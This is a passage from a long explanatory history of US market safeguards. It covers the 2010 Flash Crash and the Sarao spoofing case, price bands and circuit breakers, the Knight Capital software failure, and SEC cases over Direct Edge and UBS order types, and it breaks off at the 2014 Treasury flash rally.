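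Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the link between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of the E-mini and the SPY matched, so a seller of E-minis can also reach buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link broke and left the mutual fund company with only the buyers on CME.

Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's own trading records as well as market data. Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different venues drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest point, sellers of the E-mini were asking over 1% less than buyers of the SPY were offering. Anyone who bought one $55,000 contract and sold the same amount of the SPY could have made about $550 almost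 without risk, but too few traders did so to close the gap. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its trades.

Donohue had told the advisory committee that the E-mini and the SPY moved "virtually in tandem" until the pause. His evidence was a chart of half an hour of trading, which is a coarse test for gaps that may last a fraction of a second. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence suggestive. It need not contradict the official account, since arbitrageurs could have passed on the selling for several minutes and then stopped. Yueshen proposes that a measure of the gaps between venues might give investors a few minutes' warning of the next crash, but how often it would raise a false alarm cannot be judged from one crash.

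### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, the CFTC and the US Justice Department brought civil and criminal cases against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. They accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders that he intended to cancel. According to the charges, Sarao filled the selling side of the book with large orders a little above the market price and made sure that nobody could buy from him. Traders looking at the book would have seen what appeared to be many sellers and might have lowered their own prices. The authorities said that this had contributed to the crash. Terrence Hendershott, one of the economists who wrote the study of the NYSE's automated quotes, gave an affidavit in support of the CFTC's case.

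Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim with CME's order book data, which show the ten best prices on each side, timestamped to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell came to outnumber offers to buy by a wide margin, but only at prices some distance from the market. That fits what the authorities said Sarao had done. The researchers then tested, on several sample days, whether imbalances that far from the market price predicted the next price move. They found little or no relationship, and any effect was tiny.

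They concluded that Sarao's orders probably did not cause the crash, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that result. They preferred the official explanation of a nervous market and a badly designed sale. They could not rule Sarao out, because they had no access to the code of the other programs trading that afternoon. If some of those programs were reading the deeper levels of the order book and withdrew because of his orders, the book alone would not show it.

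In early 2016 Sarao was fighting extradition to the United States, according to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*. He lost, and that November he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much his spoofing contributed to the crash on May 6.

### What supervisors could see

CME's staff had the best view of anyone. Every E-mini order went through one matching engine, more than 10,000 automated trading systems had registered with the exchange, and staff had tools for watching them in real time. But between 2:00 and 3:00 that afternoon, about 8,300 accounts were active and the system handled more than 3 million messages, or over 800 a second, which was too many for anyone to read as they arrived.

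Staff could review the messages later, and by June 22 they had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. They had focused on traders whose activity was significant or seemed to need a closer look. Sarao's orders were in the same order book that afternoon, so even a complete record was of limited use until someone knew what to look for.

The stock market had no single record like CME's. Trading was spread over many exchanges, dark pools and brokers, and the agencies had to ask each for its data. CFTC and SEC staff wrote that this process was "neither standardized nor fully automated", even though trading now took place in microseconds. To reconstruct a few hours of trading, they had to combine and check hundreds of millions of pieces of data on thousands of products.

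Five days after the crash, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer. The preliminary report came out a week later and listed six hypotheses and findings to pursue. Staff had found no sign of a typing mistake, computer hacking or terrorism, but could not completely exclude any of them. The final report did not come out until October 1, as Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*. It had taken nearly five months to explain an event that lasted about half an hour, and the delay was one reason the SEC later ordered a single audit trail for the stock market.

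### Brakes that worked in one place

After the crash of 1987, American exchanges agreed to halt all trading at the same time if the Dow fell far enough. The thresholds in 2010 were 10%, 20% and 30%. On May 6 the Dow's fall stopped just short of 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have set off a halt.

CME also checked orders before they reached the market. For example, it rejected any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, to guard against typing mistakes. The mutual fund company's program sent many small orders, so each one passed these checks. The people running the program were best placed to stop the sale by hand. They had 13 minutes before the pause, which was plenty of time to switch the program off if they realised it was using up the available buy orders.

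The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing things down. If a share moved too far too quickly, the exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower mode so that more buyers or sellers could come forward. Other venues had no duty to wait, and Regulation NMS let them trade past the NYSE's prices while it was in slow mode. Orders went to venues with fewer buyers, and Donohue argued that this drove prices down further. He gave three examples:

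| Company | NYSE slowed trading | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

The first two fit the argument. But by Donohue's own figures, 3M reached its lowest price almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it, so the slow mode cannot have caused that fall. Some market participants told the agencies that the pauses had helped by attracting buyers who absorbed part of the selling. The pauses could have steadied prices on the NYSE while worsening them for sellers whose orders had gone to other exchanges.

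### Which trades to cancel

The exchanges still had to decide what to do about shares sold for a cent. They cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the last price at 2:40. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15, a fall of 62.5%, got it back, but one who had sold the same share for $17, a fall of 57.5%, had to accept the loss.

Cancelling trades could also hurt people who had helped steady the market. Suppose a trader bought a share at $15 and sold it at $30 a minute later. The exchange would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand, and the trader would then owe a share that might cost $40 to replace. Anyone who fears this has a reason to stay away from the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

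Donohue complained of "significant confusion" over which stock trades would stand. CME cancelled none of its own trades that day, and it published in advance the price range within which it would never cancel a trade. The agencies' staff agreed that the stock exchanges needed a more consistent and predictable procedure for cancelling trades. Cancelling trades gave some investors their money back without anyone having to establish who was at fault, and the authorities did not charge a trader over the crash until five years later.

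## 2010 to 2013: trading halts, order limits and the Knight Capital failure

The exchanges cancelled the worst trades of May 6 after the damage had already happened. Over the next three years, the SEC and the exchanges introduced safeguards that act earlier, either by preventing trades at extreme prices or by stopping faulty orders before they leave the broker.

### Price bands for single stocks

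The SEC approved the first of these safeguards, as a trial, five weeks after the crash. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved by 10% or more within five minutes, the exchange that listed it would pause trading in it for five minutes. Donohue explained that every other venue had to stop as well, so orders could no longer bypass a pause as they had bypassed the NYSE's slow mode. But the pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, and a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

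The replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price. Exchanges began using it in April 2013, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the system permanent. For most of the day, the band extends 5% either way for large companies' shares that cost more than $3, and 10% for most other shares above that price. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

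Suppose trades in a large company's shares have averaged $25.00 over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price. Five percent of it is $1.25, so nobody can buy or sell the shares below $23.75 or above $26.25.

Now a large seller arrives and buyers back away. Sellers cut their prices until the lowest offer on any exchange is $23.75, which puts the share in a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the listing exchange must pause trading everywhere for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five. The same steps apply in reverse when buyers push the price up to $26.25.

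Trading resumes with an auction at the listing exchange. The auction price might be $22.80, well below the old limit, so a pause can delay a large fall but does not rule one out. After a crash in August 2015, the exchanges changed this step to avoid repeated pauses in the same share. No venue can now resume trading until the auction is complete. If the auction needs more time, the exchange extends it and gradually widens the range of prices it will accept.

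The band also moves with the market. The reference price changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from the old one, so an average of $24.80 would leave the limits unchanged, while an average of $24.60 would shift them to $23.37 and $25.83. A share can therefore lose much more than 5% in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough for the average to keep up.

SEC economists found evidence, depending on the method they used, that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the 2010 pauses had. The exchanges found that they had to cancel fewer trades. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. Roughly nine in ten limit states ended within 15 seconds without a pause. The committee, which represents the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to change the bands, although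 the number of pauses does not show how many were useful.

### Halts for the whole market

Donohue had warned in 2010 that pauses in single stocks could disrupt trading in index-based products. The 50 largest companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by value, and if several of them stopped trading at once, nobody would have an up-to-date figure for the index. He wanted new market-wide halts as soon as possible.

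The SEC approved them on May 31, 2012, the same day as the price bands, according to JD Supra's *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. They replaced the old Dow thresholds with lower ones based on the S&P 500. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC page for investors, sets out the rules. The second column below shows where each threshold would fall if the index had closed at 6,000 the day before:

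| Fall since previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The halts apply to shares, options and futures together, so sellers cannot move from one market to another. If the S&P 500 fell as much as the Dow did on May 6, 2010, and at the same time of day, trading would now stop for 15 minutes.

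### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Price bands do not stop a firm from mistakenly buying a billion dollars' worth of shares at ordinary prices. The SEC tried to prevent that kind of error at the broker.

Customers reach an exchange through a broker that is a member, and each order carries that broker's identifier. By 2010, some brokers let customers who traded at high speed send orders straight to an exchange, bypassing the broker's own systems. In the riskiest version, called "naked" access, the broker ran no checks and might not know about trading for which it was legally responsible.

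The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually known as the Market Access Rule, ended naked access. The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule requires software to check each order before it goes out. One check compares the total value of a customer's orders with a credit limit the broker has set for that customer. Another applies a similar limit to the broker's own trading. Some firms wanted these limits to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, because a firm can take on a huge exposure before the first reports of its trades come back. But it allowed brokers to count an order at less than its full value if a tested model showed that many such orders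 never trade.

The software must also reject likely duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit would not catch the mistake, but a comparison with the market price would. Other checks block orders that would break a trading halt or involve shares the customer is not allowed to trade. Only people the broker has authorised can use the system, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of every trade.

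The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It can buy the software from an independent supplier, but only its own staff can change the settings. The SEC reasoned that the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order and is responsible for all trading under its identifier. It also said that a customer in charge of its own limits "would be policing itself". As an exception, a broker can leave some legal checks, such as surveillance for manipulation, to another registered broker that knows the customer better.

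Exclusive control also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. The NYSE told the SEC that an exchange needs a specific party to answer for each order, and that tracing the order back through a chain of brokers would be impractical. Each broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The main requirements took effect in July 2011.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

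Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in the American stock market, handled about 10% of all trading in listed shares. Just over a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The SEC describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The error was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100. SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone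 switched Power Peg back on, it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new NYSE program for small investors, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or yes/no setting, that had once activated the old function. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one when copying the new code to them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag would now run the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

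The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when some orders for early trading reached SMARS and an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with the old code. For each one, it kept sending orders long after the customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

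Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers still held the old code, so the flag on incoming orders now activated Power Peg on all eight servers.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other traders were also affected, because the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

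A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $170,000 a second, although the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions. At that rate, a ten-minute meeting about what to do would have cost about $100 million.

### What would have stopped it

Senior employees at Knight noticed at the open that large positions were building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. But their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already.

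Failing to understand the problem did more harm. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where new ones came from. The 97 emails named both SMARS and Power Peg, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault. Without knowing the cause, staff attempted a fix that spread the fault from one server to eight.

Knight could still have stopped the orders without understanding them. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and would have exceeded the limit within the first second. The Market Access Rule already required an automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure. One of Knight's trading groups used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, so the firm had the technology. Comparing the orders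 leaving SMARS with those going in would also have exposed the fault almost at once.

The simplest manual safeguard would have been a kill switch, a control that cancels a system's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It works whatever the cause, but it cannot undo completed trades, and it interrupts legitimate business. SMARS handled about 1% of American share trading, so disconnecting it would have been much less disruptive than disconnecting all of Knight. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. But someone has to be willing to use the switch before knowing what is wrong. Knight had no procedure to guide its staff in an emergency, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

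Holding someone responsible was easier, since every order carried Knight's identifier and the firm bore its own trading loss. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the Market Access Rule. The penalty equaled about 70 seconds of the loss, and the SEC brought the case against the firm alone.

The SEC's findings also show how little Knight's annual reviews had achieved. When Knight first assessed its controls, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to set live prices. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send faulty orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule required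 him to certify that the controls themselves complied, but neither he nor the staff who reported to him had noticed the difference.

### Regulation SCI

Exchanges' own computers can fail as well. The SEC (2014) adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) on November 19 of that year, requiring exchanges and certain other venues to keep their systems secure and able to handle heavy trading. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) lists stress tests, searches for weak points and disaster recovery plans among the minimum requirements. Covered organisations must send an annual compliance report to their boards and the SEC, and exchanges must make some of their members take part in tests of backup systems. The rule covered about 44 organisations at first, according to Mondaq, and did not extend to brokers in general, so a firm like Knight would have been covered only if it ran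 a large enough trading venue. The SEC proposed a wider version in 2023 but later withdrew it, according to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*.

### Automatic limits and human judgement

These safeguards took many decisions away from people. A Floor Official at the NYSE could consider why a share was falling and suggest a sensible price, whereas a price band triggers the same pause after a typing mistake as after news of a fraud. The SEC's criticism of Knight also supported relying less on people, since one of the faults it found was that the firm's monitoring tool "relied entirely on human monitoring".

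But people still choose the limits and can correct them. Until the 2019 change, the price bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. When they narrowed at 9:45, some traders had not yet updated their offers, which set off unnecessary pauses. The exchanges found that more than 21% of all limit states and pauses came between 9:45 and 9:50. They proposed using the narrower bands from the start of the day, and the SEC agreed. A few people corrected a problem that had affected thousands of trading decisions, and they did it by looking at months of data rather than by making decisions at high speed.

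Not all firms manage their limits well. People at Knight chose the $2 million limit but left it unconnected. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which summarizes what its examiners have found at brokers, describes firms that set limits too loose for their business or could not explain their limits. Some let an exchange choose the limits. Others raised a customer's limit during the day without a proper procedure for approving or reversing the change.

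People also still make some decisions during trading. Brokers can use "soft" blocks, which hold an order until an employee reviews it, and FINRA recommends that a supervisor then check the reasons for releasing it. The listing exchange can choose to pause a share in a "straddle state", when the best bid has fallen below the band but the lowest offer is still inside it, or the reverse at the upper limit. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, or over ten for every minute of trading, so staff can consider only a small fraction of them carefully.

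Exchanges will again rely on human judgement when overnight trading starts. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) gives the start date as December 6, 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of at least 20% either way between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. When a share reaches the edge of its band, the listing exchange will decide whether to halt it, for example because orders keep arriving at prices outside the band. There will be no automatic pause. Any halt will last for the rest of the overnight session, so that trading can resume when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present.

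## 2009 to 2015: order types written for fast traders

Price bands and broker checks deal with faulty orders. An exchange handles an ordinary order according to its order type, a set of instructions for pricing, showing, ranking and cancelling the order. Market and limit orders are the simplest types. Exchanges added many others after Regulation NMS, and in 2015 the SEC fined two exchanges whose computers had not handled orders as their rules described.

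### Orders that would lock the market

A market is locked when the highest bid for a share equals the lowest offer, and crossed when the bid is higher than the offer. Under Regulation NMS, exchanges must have rules that require their members to avoid displaying prices that lock or cross another exchange's best price.

Suppose the best bid for a share is $7.99 and the best offer, on another exchange, is $8.00. A trader sends an order to buy at $8.00 to EDGA, an exchange run by Direct Edge. EDGA has no seller at that price, so it would normally add the order to its book and display a bid of $8.00, which would lock the market.

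EDGA could pass the order on to the exchange with the seller, but many traders refuse this because of the fees. In 2010 and early 2011, according to *Financial Regulation, Clientele Segmentation, and Stock Exchange Order Types* (Li, Ye and Zheng, 2021), the NYSE paid a rebate of 0.13 cents a share when an order waiting in its book traded, but charged 0.30 cents a share for an order it passed to another exchange. The difference of 0.43 cents is large for a market maker who hopes to earn a one-cent spread.

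If the trader refuses, the exchange can cancel the order or "slide" it, which here means displaying it at $7.99. The exchange then has to decide whether the order can still trade at $8.00 while it waits, and where it stands in the queue once the seller at $8.00 has gone.

### Who is first when the price moves

Direct Edge had three order types for this situation, called Single Re-Price, Price Adjust and Hide Not Slide. Suppose three buyers each send EDGA an order for 100 shares at $8.00, one second apart, and none of them allows EDGA to send the order to another exchange. EDGA displays all three at $7.99. A few seconds later somebody buys the last shares on offer at $8.00, and the best offer on any exchange rises to $8.01, so EDGA can now display bids at $8.00.

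| Order type | Time of arrival | Highest price it can pay while waiting | After the best offer rises to $8.01 | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Re-Price | 10:00:00 | $7.99 | Stays at $7.99 | Third |
| Price Adjust | 10:00:01 | $7.99 | Moves to $8.00 with a new time | Second |
| Hide Not Slide | 10:00:02 | $8.00 | Appears at $8.00 with its original time | First |

The last buyer to arrive is now first in the queue, and the first to arrive is last. The Price Adjust buyer may rank below second, because a newcomer who bids $8.00 just as the price moves can get an earlier time than the one EDGA gives the returning order. The Hide Not Slide buyer also had an advantage before the price moved, because a seller willing to accept $7.99 would have traded first with that buyer, whose hidden bid was a cent higher than the others.

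On EDGX, Direct Edge's larger exchange, a Hide Not Slide order waited at the midpoint between the best bid and offer ($7.995 in this example) and could sometimes trade at up to $8.00. When the price moved, the order received a new timestamp but still ranked ahead of nearly all other orders at $8.00.

### One firm's request

The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015) traces Hide Not Slide to a high-frequency trading firm, which the SEC calls Trading Firm A. In late 2008, when Direct Edge still ran its two markets as ECNs, the firm complained that its orders lost their place in the queue whenever the system slid them. It asked for an alternative similar to what some other venues offered, and said it would then probably send Direct Edge 12 to 15 million orders a day instead of 4 to 5 million.

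Direct Edge introduced the Hide Not Slide order type in May 2009 and emailed its subscribers a notice explaining the main advantage, which was that orders would lose their priority unless they used the new type. Direct Edge soon changed how the type worked but never sent all its members a new notice.

The changes began when Direct Edge planned an order type that would trade only at the midpoint. It intended to rank these orders ahead of Hide Not Slide orders, and asked Trading Firm A and a second high-frequency firm, Trading Firm B, for their views. Both objected, arguing that Hide Not Slide users had displayed an order and offered a more generous price, and Direct Edge then ranked Hide Not Slide orders first.

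Trading Firm B also wanted an exception to the "post only" instruction. This instruction normally prevents an order from trading until it has joined the book, so that it earns a rebate. The firm wanted to trade at once and pay a fee when the better price was worth more than the lost rebate. Direct Edge built this exception too.

An exchange has good reason to consult its customers on a new product. The SEC objected because Direct Edge fully explained the resulting order type, Hide Not Slide, to both firms, to another high-frequency firm and to some members who asked, but did not put the same information in any document for the whole membership.

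Direct Edge also changed the default order type, which applied when a member gave no instruction. When the exchanges opened in July 2010, the default was Hide Not Slide. In October Direct Edge switched it to Price Adjust, and a month later it switched EDGA back. Before the October change, staff noted that Direct Edge could lose substantial revenue if important high-frequency firms forgot to mark their orders Hide Not Slide, so they reminded those firms. Other members could find the new default in the technical specifications, but a member who did not understand Hide Not Slide had little reason to ask for it.

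### Haim Bodek's complaint

Haim Bodek, whose firm Trading Machines had been doing badly, learned about the Hide Not Slide order type at a Direct Edge holiday party on December 2, 2009. According to Bodek's account in ThinkAdvisor (2015), he had been sending ordinary limit orders and thought a software bug was hurting them, but Direct Edge's sales director told him he was using the wrong order type. The director recommended Hide Not Slide and said Direct Edge had created it to attract high-frequency firms.

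Bodek took the matter to the SEC, and his lawyers, Hagens Berman, say that his 2011 whistleblower complaint prompted the case against Direct Edge. They also say that he received awards for this case and for a later one against the NYSE's exchanges. The SEC's findings support Bodek's account of where the order type came from, but they do not show that it caused the firm's poor results. They also show how hard the system was to understand from outside. The May 2009 notice was on Direct Edge's website throughout, yet Bodek, a professional trader, learned why Hide Not Slide mattered only through a chance conversation.

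### One process in the rules, three in the computer

From July 2010 to late 2014, the rules that EDGA and EDGX had filed with the SEC described a single "displayed price sliding process". A member who relied on this text would have misjudged all three order types:

- The rules gave an order a new time when it returned to its original price, but a Hide Not Slide order on EDGA usually kept its old one.
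- They did not mention the midpoint, where Hide Not Slide orders on EDGX waited.
- They did not explain that a Price Adjust order would rank at the lower price while it waited.
- They provided for an order to return to its original price, which a Single Re-Price order never did.

Some of the system's behaviour apparently surprised Direct Edge too. Suppose a seller was already offering shares on EDGX at $8.00 when a Hide Not Slide order to buy at $8.00 arrived, marked "post only". That marking meant the order had to join the book before it could trade, so it did not trade with the waiting seller. If a second seller then arrived at $8.00, that seller traded with the buyer while the first was still waiting. After members complained that orders were jumping the queue, Direct Edge changed the system on September 2, 2010, but it did not file this change with the SEC either.

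EDGA and EDGX agreed to a $14 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2015) said the penalty was the largest against a national securities exchange and the case was its first mainly about order types. By then BATS Global Markets, another exchange operator, had merged with Direct Edge and owned both exchanges.

### The UBS dark pool

Three days later the SEC announced a similar case against UBS, the bank that ran one of the largest American dark pools. Regulation NMS requires orders for shares worth a dollar or more to be priced in whole cents, so that nobody can jump the queue by paying a trivial amount extra. The SEC (2015) found that UBS had offered an order type, PrimaryPegPlus, that let traders do this by bidding the best price plus a percentage of the spread. With a best bid of $50.00 and a best offer of $50.02, adding 10% of the spread gave a bid of $50.002.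 For an extra 20 cents on 100 shares, the trader moved ahead of everyone bidding $50.00. When UBS launched the order type in June 2010, traders could add as little as 1% of the spread, which in this example is two cents on 100 shares.

The seller in such a trade received a slightly better price, but UBS offered the order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency firms. One employee suggested telling all subscribers, but the dark pool's manager preferred to wait for results from two high-frequency firms. Another employee deleted the passage about the order type from the instructions before sending them to a prospective customer. About 8 of the 35 firms that were subscribers at launch never learned of PrimaryPegPlus from UBS.

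UBS had told the SEC, in a confidential form describing the dark pool, that the pool accepted only whole-cent prices. But SEC examiners found the order type, and UBS withdrew it in March 2011. UBS settled for more than $14.4 million, including a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2015), without admitting or denying the findings.

UBS had also not disclosed a feature that let customers who paid for its trading algorithms avoid trading with market makers and high-frequency firms. Fast traders were therefore sometimes among those left uninformed.

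### What the SEC knew

The SEC had kept its legal power over both venues. It published Direct Edge's proposed rules for comment in September 2009 and reviewed them before registering the exchanges in March 2010. The rules described the system, but nobody outside Direct Edge seems to have compared that description with what the computers did. Three test orders like those in the example above would have revealed the difference.

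In July 2011, Direct Edge began sending SEC staff draft changes to the rule on price sliding, and Bodek's complaint dates from the same year. Staff then had reason to know that the text needed work, so the delay in correcting it is harder to attribute to lack of knowledge after that point. Some drafts were incomplete, however, and the SEC points out that the exchanges could have filed a formal change at any time. Direct Edge did not file corrected rules until July and August 2014. The SEC approved them that autumn, after the exchanges had dropped Single Re-Price, according to the SEC's approval for EDGA.

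On the four tests of practical oversight, the SEC's main failure was in understanding the system, and this delayed the other remedies. Machine speed alone does not explain this failure, because the queue rules were fixed instructions that staff could have tested at their own pace. At UBS, examiners found an illegal order type within nine months of its launch, even though the form was wrong. The SEC could still hold both companies responsible once it had the facts.

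### Who uses complex order types

Exchanges can fairly reply that complicated rules require complicated order types. An exchange has to do something with a bid that would lock the market, and letting the trader keep a place in the queue is a defensible choice. The SEC approved Hide Not Slide after the exchanges had described it properly.

Li and colleagues tested the wider defence of complex order types with 3.2 billion order messages for 109 NYSE stocks, covering January 2010 to March 2011. They concluded that most complex types help traders comply with regulations or avoid their effects. Plain market and limit orders made up less than 10% of trading volume. Over the 30 days after a trade, a $10,000 market order lost an average of about $24, and a plain limit order of the same size lost about $50.

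Outside the opening and closing auctions, 57% of volume came from orders that could not be sent to another exchange. These orders tended to be first to capture small, quick profits. Traders with better long-term information used other complex types. One type helps companies follow an SEC rule on buying back their own shares, and shares bought with it rose by about 7% over the next 30 days. Reserve orders, which hide part of a large order, came in two versions. After 30 days, trades made with the version that could be sent to other exchanges had gained $40 on $10,000, while trades made with the version that could not had lost $8.

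These results show that complex order types served more than one kind of trader. But the data did not identify the traders, so the researchers inferred who they were from how the trades turned out. The losses on plain orders may reflect who uses them rather than any fault in the orders. The study covers only the NYSE, so it cannot show whether ordinary investors gained from Hide Not Slide. Even when an order type is useful, an exchange should explain it fully to everyone who competes in the same queue.

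### What exchanges must file, and how many types remain

In 2010, as now, an exchange had to file any rule change with the SEC, which published it for comment. The requirement covered any material aspect of how the exchange's systems operated, unless an existing rule already fairly implied it. Technical specifications were not a substitute for a filing. Some changes took effect on filing, while others needed approval first.

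The Direct Edge settlement added duties that applied only to EDGA and EDGX. They had to record who asked for a new order type and why, assess its likely effects, and give all members the same information. For three years, their chief executive had to certify that the rules described every order type. The first certificate had to include written evidence, which is more than Knight Capital's chief executive had provided.

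Both exchanges kept revising their rules. In a March 2015 Federal Register notice, EDGA added detail on how it ranked and executed orders, without substantively changing the system. That July, EDGX filed to replace Hide Not Slide with an instruction called Display-Price Sliding (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2015). In a 2026 filing that Bureauify reproduces, EDGA proposed to "more accurately describe" the prices at which hidden orders wait and trade.

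The number of order types today depends on how one counts. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) cites a letter from the broker Robinhood mentioning an estimate of 2,000 variations. The estimate may be old, since the same page of the letter relies on a 2012 news report. A representative of the trading firm Optiver told the SEC the firm uses about 50 complex order types. An NYSE representative said the exchange could drop many of its order types if the ban on locked markets ended.

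The SEC proposed in June 2026 to repeal both that ban and the rule against trade-throughs. It now believes the two rules helped increase the number of order types, and that the resulting complexity may favour the most sophisticated traders. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that changes could come in early 2027. Repeal alone would not remove any order type, because each exchange would still have its own rules against locked markets and would have to decide whether to drop them.

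## 2014 to 2020: later crashes test the safeguards

Exchanges designed their new price bands and halts in response to the crash of May 6, 2010. The next sudden and unexplained price swing came in government bonds, which the bands did not cover.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. A Treasury pays fixed interest, so its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it now, falls when its price rises.

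On the morning of October 15, 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury fell from 2.02% at 9:33 to 1.86% just over six minutes later. By 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. A fall of 16 basis points, or 0.16 percentage points, raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1.4%. The yield's range for the whole day was 37 basis points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of which had major policy announcements, but nobody could find any news from 9:33 on October 15.

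Staff from the U.S. Department of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC investigated, and published their findings nine months later in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). They used records from CME and the two main electronic platforms for Treasuries to identify the firms behind the orders, and compared October 15 with 16 other days.

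Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by computer, usually did more than half of the trading. While prices were rising that morning, their share of trading in the ten-year bond reached 73.5%, and the banks' share fell to 21.4%. To protect themselves, banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and at times had almost nothing on offer, while the trading firms kept their gap narrow but made their orders smaller. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the quantity of waiting orders was about a fifth of its average for the year, although trading volume was six to ten times its usual level.

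Some firms switched off their automated quotes and went back to trading by hand or by phone. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it probably left even fewer orders in the book.

The records also showed that some of the trading firms' programs kept offering bonds to buyers as the price rose, while others bought aggressively in the same minutes. The aggressive buying mostly added to positions they already had, so it was not just hedging. Because the two kinds of trading nearly cancelled out, the firms' combined position barely changed.

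### Why five agencies found no single cause

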